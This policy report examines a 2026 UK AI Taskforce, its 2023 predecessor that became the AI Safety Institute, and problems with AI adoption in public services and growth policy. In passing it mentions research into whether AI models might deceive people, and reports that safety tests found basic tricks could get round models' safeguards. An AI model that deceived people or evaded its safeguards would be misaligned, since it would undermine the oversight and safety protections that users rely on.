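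Her article predates the AI Taskforce, but AI adoption looks more like the Passport Office case than the vaccine one. By September, the Institute for Government's *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* had warned that Burnham and Haigh faced an "uphill battle" against scepticism about taskforces.

### What could carry over to AI

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI adoption |
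|---|---|---|
| Goal | Vaccines for high-priority groups by mid-2021 | "Transform public services" |
| Spread of bets | Seven vaccines of four types | Several tools could compete for each task |
| Money at risk | £914 million agreed before any approval | Seldom needed for tools already on sale |
| Outside specialists | About 80 of 202 staff | Possible, but many have ties to AI companies |
| Approval of spending | One panel for the biggest purchases | Each department controls its own budget |
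| Chair | Full-time, about seven months | Hours and term unpublished |
| End | Closed after two and a half years | No date announced |

Bringing in specialists is the easiest part of the Vaccine Taskforce's approach to copy. The government could also copy the checks on Bingham's interests, which would be useful because many of the leading AI experts have worked for a handful of companies. It could approve spending faster too, at least for money that the AI Taskforce controls.

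Backing several products at once should be cheaper with AI than with vaccines. A hospital can try three note-taking tools and drop two of them for much less than the price of one vaccine contract. Deciding which to drop is harder. Every vaccine had to go through large clinical trials, and an independent regulator then decided whether it was safe and worked, but most office software isn't tested this way. A tool that saves a doctor ten minutes may also put errors in the patient's notes, and a short pilot could easily miss them. The Taskforce would have to arrange its own trials and be willing to accept bad results.

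The Vaccine Taskforce paid early because vaccines were scarce and every country wanted them. AI companies are already competing to sell to governments, so paying early for a chatbot would gain the government very little. Paying early might make more sense for computing power, or for a product that a British company is developing and no one yet sells.

The chairs' jobs also differ. Bingham set her taskforce's strategy, and ministers approved the large deals. Vallance's role under Narayan may be closer to the one he had in April 2020, when he led an expert board, than to the one Bingham took over in May. Like her, he has a direct line to the Prime Minister, but she also had a budget, a deadline and contracts to sign, and he may have none of these.

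The biggest difference between the two taskforces is in who does the work. The Vaccine Taskforce's main job was to buy a product and hand it to the NHS, which was already running 17 other vaccination programmes. NHS England thought it might need up to 46,000 staff to deploy the vaccine, but they would be doing a version of work they already knew. With AI, buying the tool is often the easy part. Job centre staff, teachers and doctors then have to change how they work, and some will have to do so again when a better model comes out. Their managers also have to decide what to do with any time saved.

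The Covid-19 Taskforce, which people mistakenly name when they mean the Vaccine Taskforce, may be the better precedent for that work. It had to get many departments to act together, which is a large part of Ilott's present job. But it also had an emergency that no department could ignore and a Prime Minister who had to make decisions about it almost every day, and Burnham is unlikely to spend that much time on software for job centres.

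The Taskforce could avoid some of these problems by choosing smaller goals. For example, it could aim to cut the time family doctors spend on notes by a fifth by the end of 2027. A team could plan for that target and check whether it had met it, but it would need the doctors' help from the start. In 2020, the people who gave the injections did not have regular senior seats on the Vaccine Taskforce's programme board until September. The government has not said whether hospitals, councils or job centres will have any say in running the AI Taskforce.

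## The first AI taskforce, 2023

Burnham was the second Prime Minister to set up an AI taskforce modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Rishi Sunak launched the first, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023. It had initial funding of £100 million and an outside chair, and it reported directly to the Prime Minister. Its remit included trials of AI in public services. Within seven months it had changed its name twice, given up the public services work and become the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

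### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is an AI system that can do many tasks because its developers have trained it on a huge amount of text, images, video or audio. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) lists GPT-3 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, as notable examples in 2023. A policy briefing of the same name contrasts foundation models with narrow AI, which developers train for a single task. A narrow system might only spot tumours on scans. A foundation model can be the "building block" for hundreds of products, so the same model might summarise a patient's notes, draft a council's letters and help a programmer write code.

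In 2023, training a foundation model took billions of words of text and computing power that could cost millions of pounds. The largest models now need far more of both. Only a few companies can afford this, most of them American, so British public services could easily come to depend on products that the government does not control. A fault in one model could also affect every product that relies on it.

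### The launch

In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the government, called for rapid action on foundation models. Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to their defence and foreign policy, and gave it its first funding on 24 April.

According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the new body would promote "broad adoption" of safe and reliable foundation models and build Britain's own capability in them. The £100 million would fund infrastructure and public service procurement. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services to begin within six months, by late October. They hoped for faster diagnoses in hospitals and more time for teachers to teach. They also wrote that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity, but did not name the research behind this figure.

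Safety was part of the remit from the start, partly because ministers thought businesses and the public would use AI more if they trusted it.

The AI Taskforce of 2026 has a very similar brief, with the same promises about public services and growth. But on the day of the 2023 launch, the government published a budget and a rough timetable for starting the first pilots, and Burnham's government has published neither.

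### The turn to safety

On 18 June 2023 Sunak's government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded Songkick, a concert listings company, and the investment fund Plural, and he co-wrote an annual report on progress in AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still mentioned growth and public services, but it now described safety research as the "key focus" for the coming months. Sunak would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

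On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" models are the most advanced at any given time. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), explained that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. The statement still gave it the jobs of researching safety, strengthening British AI and delivering uses for AI in the public sector.

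The third job had few people supporting it. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Only one of the seven members, the family doctor Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there mainly to represent public services. The six months allowed for the pilots ended on 24 October. The second progress report came out six days later, and neither report mentions a pilot.

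The summit probably explains much of this. It had a fixed date and was publicly associated with the Prime Minister, and the taskforce could prepare for it with its own researchers. The pilots would have needed hospitals or schools to cooperate, and nobody outside government was waiting for them. Burnham's Taskforce could face the same problem if an urgent new task competes with its work on adoption.

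Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, later acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety. Other accounts omitted the shift. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from an American non-profit, said that the body's purpose "has always been the same". A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* also omitted it, dating the launch to June and describing the aim as building a team to evaluate risk. Both accounts fit Hogarth's taskforce better than the one ministers had launched in April.

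### Recruiting the researchers

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the department that April and had three years of experience. Hogarth decided to measure progress by adding up the years that everyone on the research team had worked in the field:

| Date | Years of experience | Researchers |
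|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |

According to the ministerial answer from the autumn, the taskforce had 14 researchers. Headcount is a crude measure because it rises with every hire, whether or not the new employee produces anything, and it doesn't cover the taskforce's other two jobs. But the figure was public and easy to follow, and the 2026 AI Taskforce has no comparable measure.

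The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in October that recruitment was the hardest part of its work. Salaries for AI researchers had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The government could not match their pay, so it appealed to people's sense of mission and offered them a place on the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the most advanced models. Some recruits kept jobs outside government, including Yarin Gal, the first research director, who remained an associate professor at Oxford.

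The taskforce also relied on outside organisations. By the end of October it had 11 partners, including the research institute RAND, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might deceive people. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported more than 20 partners and announced his best-known recruit, Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Two early recruits were leaving. David Krueger was returning to academic work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced in October, was to collaborate in other ways.

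Most people who understood frontier AI had worked for or invested in the companies that made it, Hogarth included. He took no pay and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs that she had gone through "every single line" of his investments with him. He would sell the holdings at their value on the day he was appointed, so that he could not profit from anything he learned in the job.

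The department did not publish a list of the holdings, and Munby said ongoing updates could move markets. The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey replied that the committee would "just have to take your word for it". Vallance's interests now raise the same problem, although he comes from the drug industry and probably has fewer ties to AI companies.

### Rules and money

In June 2023 the government promised that the taskforce would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. But by September the Frontier AI Taskforce was describing itself as a start-up inside government that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of DSIT, whose permanent secretary was responsible for its spending, and it was subject to the usual Treasury controls. The Vaccine Taskforce also followed the rules, but ministers had raised its approval limits and created a special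 panel for its largest contracts. The 2023 taskforce's progress reports describe no such arrangements.

It needed them less, because its main costs were probably researchers and computing power, and it did not have to outbid other countries for a scarce product. No 10's data science team helped with computing, and the taskforce supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would later let the taskforce's researchers run larger experiments.

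Ministers set aside the £100 million at the start, but there does not seem to be a public figure for what the taskforce and the Institute spent in their first year. The spending summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) has no separate line for either body, although one heading, "Science and Research", covers almost £2 billion.

The government described the £100 million differently as the remit changed. In April the money was for infrastructure and public service procurement. In November ministers cited the same sum as proof that Britain was providing "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". That comparison is hard to accept at face value, since some of the money was originally meant for purposes other than safety.

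### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the functions of testing advanced AI systems, researching safety and sharing information with other governments, companies and academics. It was not a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release one. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the government promised to maintain the 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade if the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

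*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the next day that the other two jobs stayed in DSIT "as policy functions". But much of the work on adoption went elsewhere. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, set up the Incubator for AI (i.AI) to get AI into government services, according to ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*. One of the ideas he discussed was an "AI red box" to summarise the official papers that ministers take home at night. That December an MP asked Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, whether investment in computing power was a step towards a British large language model. She said no, and that the priority was to use AI throughout public services. She said the incubator, led by the Cabinet Office and No 10, would work on this with expertise from her department.

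Public sector adoption was in the first taskforce's remit for about six months. Three departments have housed i.AI's engineers in under three years. The team moved to DSIT with GDS in 2024 and merged with GDS in January 2025, according to the UK government's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, and is now in DCMS.

### What it produced in the first year

At Bletchley the researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of four risks: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety there. Nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, but it gave the new Institute immediate work, and by February 2024 the Institute had begun testing unreleased models.

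The Institute published its first test results in May 2024, after testing publicly available models the month before. The researchers looked at hacking, chemistry and biology, the models' ability to act independently, and the safeguards that companies build in to stop misuse. Some models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, and even basic tricks could get round the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) lists two other products. One was Inspect, free software that lets anyone run similar tests. The other was the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio chaired the report, 30 countries contributed to it, and the Institute provided its secretariat.

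This was a good result for a group that had started with one researcher, and it suggests that a taskforce can build expertise quickly inside government. It is weaker evidence that a taskforce is a good way to promote AI adoption. The researchers could test a model themselves once a company had given them access, but adoption can require persuading a hospital, for example, to change how it works. The taskforce gave up the adoption part of its remit before anyone could tell whether it would succeed.

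### Who served in both

Ollie Ilott, who now runs the AI Taskforce day to day, was director of the 2023 taskforce by September of that year. Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott from No 10. The first progress report's account of Ilott's earlier career matches his official biography and places his pandemic work in the Cabinet Office, so he did not come from the Vaccine Taskforce. In 2023 he managed the civil servants while Hogarth recruited scientists and dealt with the companies, and he may divide the work with Vallance in a similar way.

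Jade Leung, now the AI Taskforce's Security Advisor, joined the first taskforce in October 2023 and was the Institute's chief technology officer by May 2024.

The new taskforce has different leaders. Vallance stepped down as the government's chief scientific adviser in April 2023, the month the first taskforce was launched, and Narayan was not yet an MP. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on setting up the first taskforce and was vice-chair of its advisory board, has since joined Anthropic. Hogarth does not appear to have a post in the new taskforce.

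### Is AI at the centre of government for the first time?

When the Cabinet Office announced Vallance's appointment in July 2026, it said that AI would be "at the very centre of government" for the first time. No earlier government seems to have put its whole AI strategy in the Prime Minister's office, but several of the other arrangements have precedents.

| Feature | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 | New? |
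|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce chair's access | Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary | Vallance reports to the Prime Minister | Mostly not |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Clifford, then Leung | Vacant since the end of September | No |
| AI in Cabinet | A Secretary of State with a wide brief | Narayan attends, with a brief for AI alone | Partly |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Yes |
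| Public sector adoption | i.AI in the Cabinet Office until July 2024, then DSIT | Cabinet Office, with i.AI in DCMS | Partly |
| Testing of advanced models | DSIT | OPMC | Yes |

Sunak was at least as personally involved in AI as Burnham has been so far. His Cabinet discussed the technology the week before the taskforce's launch, and he chaired the Bletchley summit. In November 2023 DSIT described the taskforce's researchers as a team "at the heart of government", which was an exaggeration because the team belonged to an ordinary department. The Cabinet Office used the same phrase in the headline of its 2026 announcement.

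The law firm Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) treats Narayan's promotion as the main change. He is the first minister to attend Cabinet with AI as his whole brief. But Donelan and her successors at DSIT were also responsible for AI, and as Secretaries of State they were full members of the Cabinet and led a department. Narayan can give AI all his attention, but he has less rank and fewer staff than they did.

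The bigger change is that one unit near the Prime Minister now has both the strategy and the job of getting the public sector to follow it. In late 2023 DSIT had the strategy, while the Cabinet Office and No 10 had the incubator, i.AI. From July 2024 DSIT had both but was further from the Prime Minister. Burnham's arrangement is new, but the Taskforce does not have i.AI's engineers, who were in the Cabinet Office the last time adoption was run from there.

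## AI in public services

British governments have been trying to get AI into public services since at least 2023, and the Taskforce has inherited that work. The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 that 70 per cent of the government bodies it surveyed were piloting AI or planning to use it, a figure the chair quoted at the Public Accounts Committee hearing published as *Oral evidence* (2025). Turning pilots into services that work everywhere has been much harder. Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the same hearing that an official review's assessment of digital government was not favourable.

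### The Incubator for AI and the digital centre

Laura Gilbert, a former particle physicist who had been No 10's first director of data science, set up the Incubator for AI (i.AI) in late 2023. The team formally belonged to the Cabinet Office but reported to No 10. Two months after leaving, she described its methods to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Applicants for engineering jobs received some data, a problem and four hours to build an app, and then had to explain what they had done. Policy advisers had told her to hire at least two "Whitehall sherpas", generalists who would translate for the technologists, for every technologist, but she preferred to hire engineers who could explain their own work.

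The engineers publish their code so anyone can inspect it. One of their products, Redbox, is a chatbot that Gilbert called the government's internal answer to ChatGPT. Staff from ministers' private offices suggested it at a hackathon and made the first version with the engineers.

Gilbert found that senior politicians were enthusiastic about the team and that many junior officials wanted to learn. Others in the departments resisted because they saw a central team with political backing coming to change how they worked. The Taskforce is also a central team with political backing, so it can expect some of the same resistance.

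i.AI is also small. A job advertisement from before the July reorganisation, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Head of Applied AI Engineering*, describes a team of about 60. It can build a tool for the whole country, but it cannot send engineers to every hospital and council that might use one.

Starmer's government merged i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office, which was responsible for strategy and the digital profession, into GDS to create its "digital centre of government". Munby told the Public Accounts Committee that because AI expertise was so scarce, there was a benefit in having "one throat to choke". She also said that departments would still do most of the work.

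The merger was slow. DSIT took charge of the teams in September 2024, but the staff were not due to transfer formally until 1 June 2025. Burnham closed the department less than fourteen months after that date.

The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI adoption, along with the Government Commercial Agency, which helps departments buy technology. But GDS and i.AI went to DCMS, so neither of Narayan's two departments hosts them, as Dunlop pointed out in July.

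Gilbert told MPs in 2025 that if the digital centre had the right backing, "it does not matter where it sits". That is a reasonable defence of almost any structure, including Burnham's, but also a reason not to move the same people twice in two years, which she complained about in 2026.

### What the trials found

The largest trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. About 20,000 staff in twelve government organisations used it from October to December 2024, and GDS asked them how much time it saved. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a normal working day. Over a year this would come to nearly two weeks, the figure ministers publicised.

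The users estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. The trial had no comparison group and did not show what users did with the 26 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, as it then was, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences over the same three months. Its evaluators used diaries and interviews, and watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those using Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than those without it, though they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

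The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. This is consistent with the larger trial, because a person can save 26 minutes a day in small pieces and still produce the same amount. The department's study was much smaller, but it is the better guide to whether AI will save the government money.

Both trials tested software from late 2024, and current models are far better at data analysis, so the Excel result is probably out of date. The question about productivity still applies, because the answer depends on how managers reorganise work. Richard Pope, the first product manager of GOV.UK, made a similar point to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. He advised starting small and redesigning the service, since "you cannot just digitise what is there".

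Ministers have nevertheless made very large claims. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's June report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), named hype as one of four barriers to digital government, citing an unsupported estimate of £45 billion in productivity gains.

The plans for health in 2026 are bigger than the trials. In July the NHS announced a "major rollout" of AI tools to speed up care and cut waiting times, as part of a £10 billion programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). The announcement was not an evaluation, but a rollout on that scale offers a chance to run a good one because some hospitals will get the tools before others. The NHS could compare waiting times and error rates at hospitals with and without the tools over the same months.

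### The Public Accounts Committee's deadlines

The Public Accounts Committee began an inquiry into the government's use of AI in October 2024. It reported on 26 March 2025, according to the inquiry's record, *Use of AI in Government* (2024). The MPs concluded that old technology, poor data and a shortage of skills were putting the government's AI plans at risk. Ministers accepted most of the recommendations and gave dates for carrying them out.

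On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian, Munby's successor at DSIT, told the committee that most of those dates had slipped. The table is based on a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

| Commitment | First date | New date | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost to run, and what it costs not to fix them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | No public sign of completion |
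| Track the money meant for fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | No public sign of completion |
| Explain how the government will close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | – | Sent on 11 May 2026 |
| Improve how public bodies buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 | No public sign of completion |
| Issue guidance on reporting digital and AI performance, and get digital expertise onto departments' boards | June 2026 | December 2026 | Due this month |

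Mian attributed the delays mostly to staffing and reorganisation. The work on the cost of old systems was late because DSIT had needed time to staff it. Two of the teams that advise departments on buying technology were being restructured. He said the new dates would keep the work "robust, feasible and aligned" with other priorities.

Nine weeks later his department no longer existed. The government does not appear to have told the committee that it met the September deadline or either of the autumn ones, though some of the work may well have been finished without an announcement. Several departments are now responsible for the commitments. GDS, which is in DCMS, probably has most of the work on old systems and skills. The Treasury shares responsibility for tracking the money, and the Cabinet Office has the Government Commercial Agency.

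Even the commitment that DSIT said it had completed needed more work. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, wrote again in mid-June (*Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). Mian replied on 14 July about the work of Government Digital and Data, and described the digital workforce strategy as still "forthcoming". Burnham took office six days later, the day the government's response to *Rewiring the state* was due.

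### Old computer systems

Civil servants call systems "legacy" when they are out of date, hard to maintain or no longer supported by their makers. According to the Public Accounts Committee's 2025 report, an estimated 28 per cent of central government's systems were legacy. Of the 72 legacy systems that the government considered riskiest, 21 had no money set aside for repairs.

Old computer systems make AI harder to use. An assistant for benefits staff has to read a claimant's record and perhaps update it. If the record is in a 1990s system that modern software cannot connect to, someone has to build a connection or copy the information across by hand, which can take up all the time the assistant was meant to save.

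Disagreement over what counts as legacy IT makes it hard to plan repairs. At an October 2025 hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025), Dame Chi Onwurah noted that DSIT's estimates of the legacy share ranged from 10 per cent to as much as 60 per cent. Jason Liggins, who runs a data centre company part-owned by the Cabinet Office, told her that the government counted any system as legacy, however new, if it was outside the public cloud (computing that many customers rent from companies such as Amazon or Microsoft). Onwurah said this definition was simplistic, to put it mildly.

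The Public Accounts Committee had also asked for a single ranked list of old systems. In May 2026 DSIT replied that it could not produce one from the data it had collected in 2024, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The data was incomplete and out of date, and the scores for how bad each system was had little to do with how much inefficiency it caused. DSIT was probably right not to rank systems on such poor evidence, but the Taskforce still has no list of the repairs that would help AI most.

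### Poor data

When Gilbert arrived in No 10 in 2020, the Prime Minister's staff were working from many Excel spreadsheets and "occasionally photographs of tables", she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Her team replaced these with about 8,000 live data feeds. Most public bodies would find this much harder, because No 10 is a small office with a great deal of authority.

One person's data is also spread across many organisations. A council may know that a teenager has stopped going to school, the NHS that she has been ill, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that her mother claims a benefit. Each may have a different address for her. An AI tool could treat her as two people or miss her, and a fluent summary would make the mistake harder to notice.

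Richard Pope recommended copying researchers who had gone through court and health databases to see what they recorded and whether it was fit for purpose. This work is slow and ministers seldom announce it, but it would show the Taskforce which services are ready for AI.

### Buying AI

The public sector spends about £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which found that departments disclosed too little about where the money went. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told the committee that one reason is that contract records have been difficult to match with spending records.

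Davies also thought that public bodies often bought badly. They tend to specify a detailed technical solution instead of the result they want, and they have been reluctant to talk to suppliers early in case a losing bidder takes them to court. This is a serious problem when buying AI, because a specification can be out of date before anyone signs the contract. The recent Procurement Act seems to have helped. In its first six months, public bodies published more than 4,500 notices inviting early conversations with suppliers.

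The government also risks lock-in, which means depending so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too expensive. *Rewiring the state* singled out Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A GDS survey found that about 60 per cent of services were in the public cloud, but Liggins could not tell MPs how they were divided among the suppliers. An assistant like Copilot could increase the dependence, because it is built into software that departments already use for nearly everything.

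The government has tried to bring in smaller companies. By May 2026 its main purchasing list for AI had 598 approved suppliers, about 85 per cent of them small or medium-sized. Being on the list only allows a company to compete for contracts, so the share of spending would be a better measure. On the government's main list for cloud services, smaller companies received 42 per cent of spending in 2023–24, Cat Little told the Public Accounts Committee.

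The Public Accounts Committee was not convinced that the government's technology buying had improved enough. In its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* in June 2026, it complained that the government had marked several of the committee's recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out.

On 31 August 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, launched the first four competitions in a £100 million programme for British AI start-ups (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). In one of them, companies will work with the health department on AI that automates routine work, coordinates care and helps staff make decisions. They can get some money upfront and will keep the rights to what they invent. This is similar to how the Vaccine Taskforce paid for products that did not exist yet. The scheme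 is part of the Sovereign AI programme. Narayan helped to announce it, but the government did not present it as the Taskforce's work.

### Skills

About 5 per cent of civil servants work in digital, data or cyber security jobs, and the government wants 10 per cent by 2030. Mian explained the plan on 11 May in another *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) to the Public Accounts Committee. The plan includes 2,000 apprentices by 2030 and a pay framework for specialists, which 36 organisations had adopted.

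The letter described the plan's limits. GDS sets standards and runs training, but departments decide whom to hire and what to pay them, within government-wide headcount caps. A department that needs a permanent engineer and can afford one may still be unable to create the post. It can hire a contractor instead, but contractors cost more. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard that they earned about three times a civil servant's salary.

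Mian estimated that departments could save £105.5 million a year by replacing contractors with permanent staff on the new pay framework. This is only about 0.4 per cent of the £26 billion. The greater benefit would be keeping people who understand a system, so that they could help when it went wrong.

Gilbert doubted that everyone in the 10 per cent would have skills that Google would pay for. She complained that the civil service chose technologists by interviewing them about their behaviour instead of testing their skills. Her own recruits accepted less than they could earn in industry, but she thought they would "feel stupid for taking the job" if the gap was more than about 30 per cent.

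Leadership is another weak point. In January 2025 Munby said that DSIT was recruiting a government chief digital officer at second permanent secretary level. Seventeen months later, the committee was still recommending that the government appoint one, at permanent secretary level. Someone of that rank could argue with department heads as an equal, which neither Ilott nor anyone in GDS can do now.

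### Public trust

*Rewiring the state* warned that the government would struggle to carry out its digital plans without public consent. The MPs had recent reasons to worry. A 2022 breach at the Ministry of Defence had exposed the details of thousands of Afghans, and sellers had later advertised data from UK Biobank, a large health research project, on Chinese shopping sites. The MPs wanted quarterly figures on data security and a public list of the departments that neglected basic precautions.

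Although AI did not cause these failures, many of its most useful applications need to combine records from several public bodies, so a single mistake could expose more about each person. People may also reasonably object to software helping to decide whether they get a benefit, even when their data is safe.

Departments are supposed to publish a record of the algorithms they use in decisions that affect the public. The Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 such records existed across government in January 2025. Publishing the rest would be cheap compared with replacing old computers, and the Taskforce could reasonably press for it first.

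### The Liverpool project

The clearest example so far of the Taskforce's own work in public services is a twelve-month partnership between i.AI and the Liverpool City Region's combined authority, which brings together six councils. Narayan and Steve Rotheram, the region's mayor, agreed the partnership on 20 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes the project as "backed by" the Taskforce.

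From January 2027, i.AI engineers will work inside the authority and the councils. They will build tools for people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work, education and training, or likely to be soon. By combining information from different services, the tools could help advisers notice earlier who needs support. Trained staff will still make every decision about a young person's support. The partners must sign data-sharing agreements and assess privacy risks before they use any personal information.

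Most of the obstacles are present here, and the plan addresses some of them. The engineers will work alongside the advisers, which addresses Gilbert's worry about outsiders, and the project will follow a charter on data and AI that local residents wrote. It is less clear how anyone will know whether the project has worked, because there does not seem to be a published target and youth unemployment can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to software. A comparison with a similar city region would help.

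The Cabinet Office and the DWP issued the announcement without DCMS, although i.AI was part of GDS when Burnham moved GDS to DCMS. The i.AI team may have moved again, or Narayan may have an arrangement with Lisa Nandy to use her engineers. Either way, the Taskforce can evidently get their help when it needs it.

If the tools worked and ministers wanted them in every job centre, the Taskforce would make this a priority, but it would then have to persuade the other departments.

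GDS would set the standards for a national version. Somebody would also have to maintain it, and if i.AI is still in GDS, Nandy's department would have to choose between that work and the team's other projects. About 60 engineers could not work inside every combined authority as they will in Liverpool.

The DWP, which runs the job centres, would have the most to decide. It would choose whether to connect the tool to its benefit records, how to train its advisers, and what to do when the tool wrongly flagged someone. The DWP might also prefer to build its own version. Richard Pope recalled that the DWP's relationship with GDS had begun very badly but produced "probably the best digital delivery team in the public sector".

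The councils would also have to agree, because they hold much of the information about teenagers who are not yet claiming benefits. The government selected Liverpool and its mayor welcomed the project, but leaders elsewhere might be less keen.

The Treasury would decide whether to provide any new money, and what kind. Government budgets separate capital spending, for building things, from resource spending, for running them. An AI tool needs engineers and computing power for as long as people use it, so most of its cost is resource spending. Resource budgets currently pay for only 43 to 46 per cent of digital spending, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wants 75 per cent. If the Treasury offered mainly capital, the DWP could afford to build the tool but might struggle to keep it running.

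The Treasury's next spending review is due in 2027, and the Liverpool partnership will run until about the end of that year. So Healey may have to decide whether to pay for a national version before the engineers in Liverpool know whether theirs has helped people find jobs.

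## AI and economic growth

The Taskforce's other stated aim is economic growth. Ministers hope that some British companies will build and sell AI products, and that a much larger number will use AI to produce more with the same staff. Most of the growth programme dates from January 2025, when Keir Starmer's government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

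Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford in July 2024 and published it six months later. Lord Vallance made the statement on it in the Lords (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025).

Clifford made fifty recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Some were about AI in government, but the main ones for the wider economy were:

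- at least twenty times more public computing power for AI research by 2030, and "AI Growth Zones" where companies could build data centres faster
- at least five valuable public datasets for researchers and companies, through a new National Data Library
- tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, and a scholarship to rival the Rhodes
- an AI champion for each key industry, and help for small firms from local bodies that they already trusted

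He also wanted the state to help create "national champions" in AI, much as Japan's industry ministry had backed companies in the 1960s.

Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs in July 2026 that the economy would gain about £7.5 billion if AI training made 10 million workers 1 per cent more productive. McDougall was describing only one programme, but reaching £400 billion would take more than fifty gains of that size.

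In January 2026 the government announced in a progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the commitments on regulation. There appears to be no newer count.

DSIT's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), from the same month, shows public AI computing capacity rising from 2 to 21 exaflops in a year, with a target of 420 by 2030. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Other achievements are harder to interpret. The government and its partners had delivered a million AI courses, for example, but one person can take several, and people who finish a course may not work differently afterwards.

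### How an AI Growth Zone works

A data centre is a building full of computers, which in this case train AI models or run them for customers. Anyone who wants to build one needs land, planning permission, finance, customers and a great deal of electricity. In an AI Growth Zone the government helps with all of these. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A mayor or group of councils prepares a bid for a site, usually with a university and some companies.
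2. Ministers choose among the bids and designate the zone. In October 2025 an MP asked whether they had formally agreed their criteria on energy, the environment and local benefits, and whether they would publish them, according to Parallel Parliament.
3. The AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, a team of officials, helps the developer to get planning permission and electricity and to find customers for the computing power.
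4. The developer raises the money, almost all of it from private investors and banks.
5. The developer applies for a grid connection and joins a queue, while the network company plans any new lines and substations. The government tries to speed this up for the zones.
6. The developer builds the data centre and the network company connects it.

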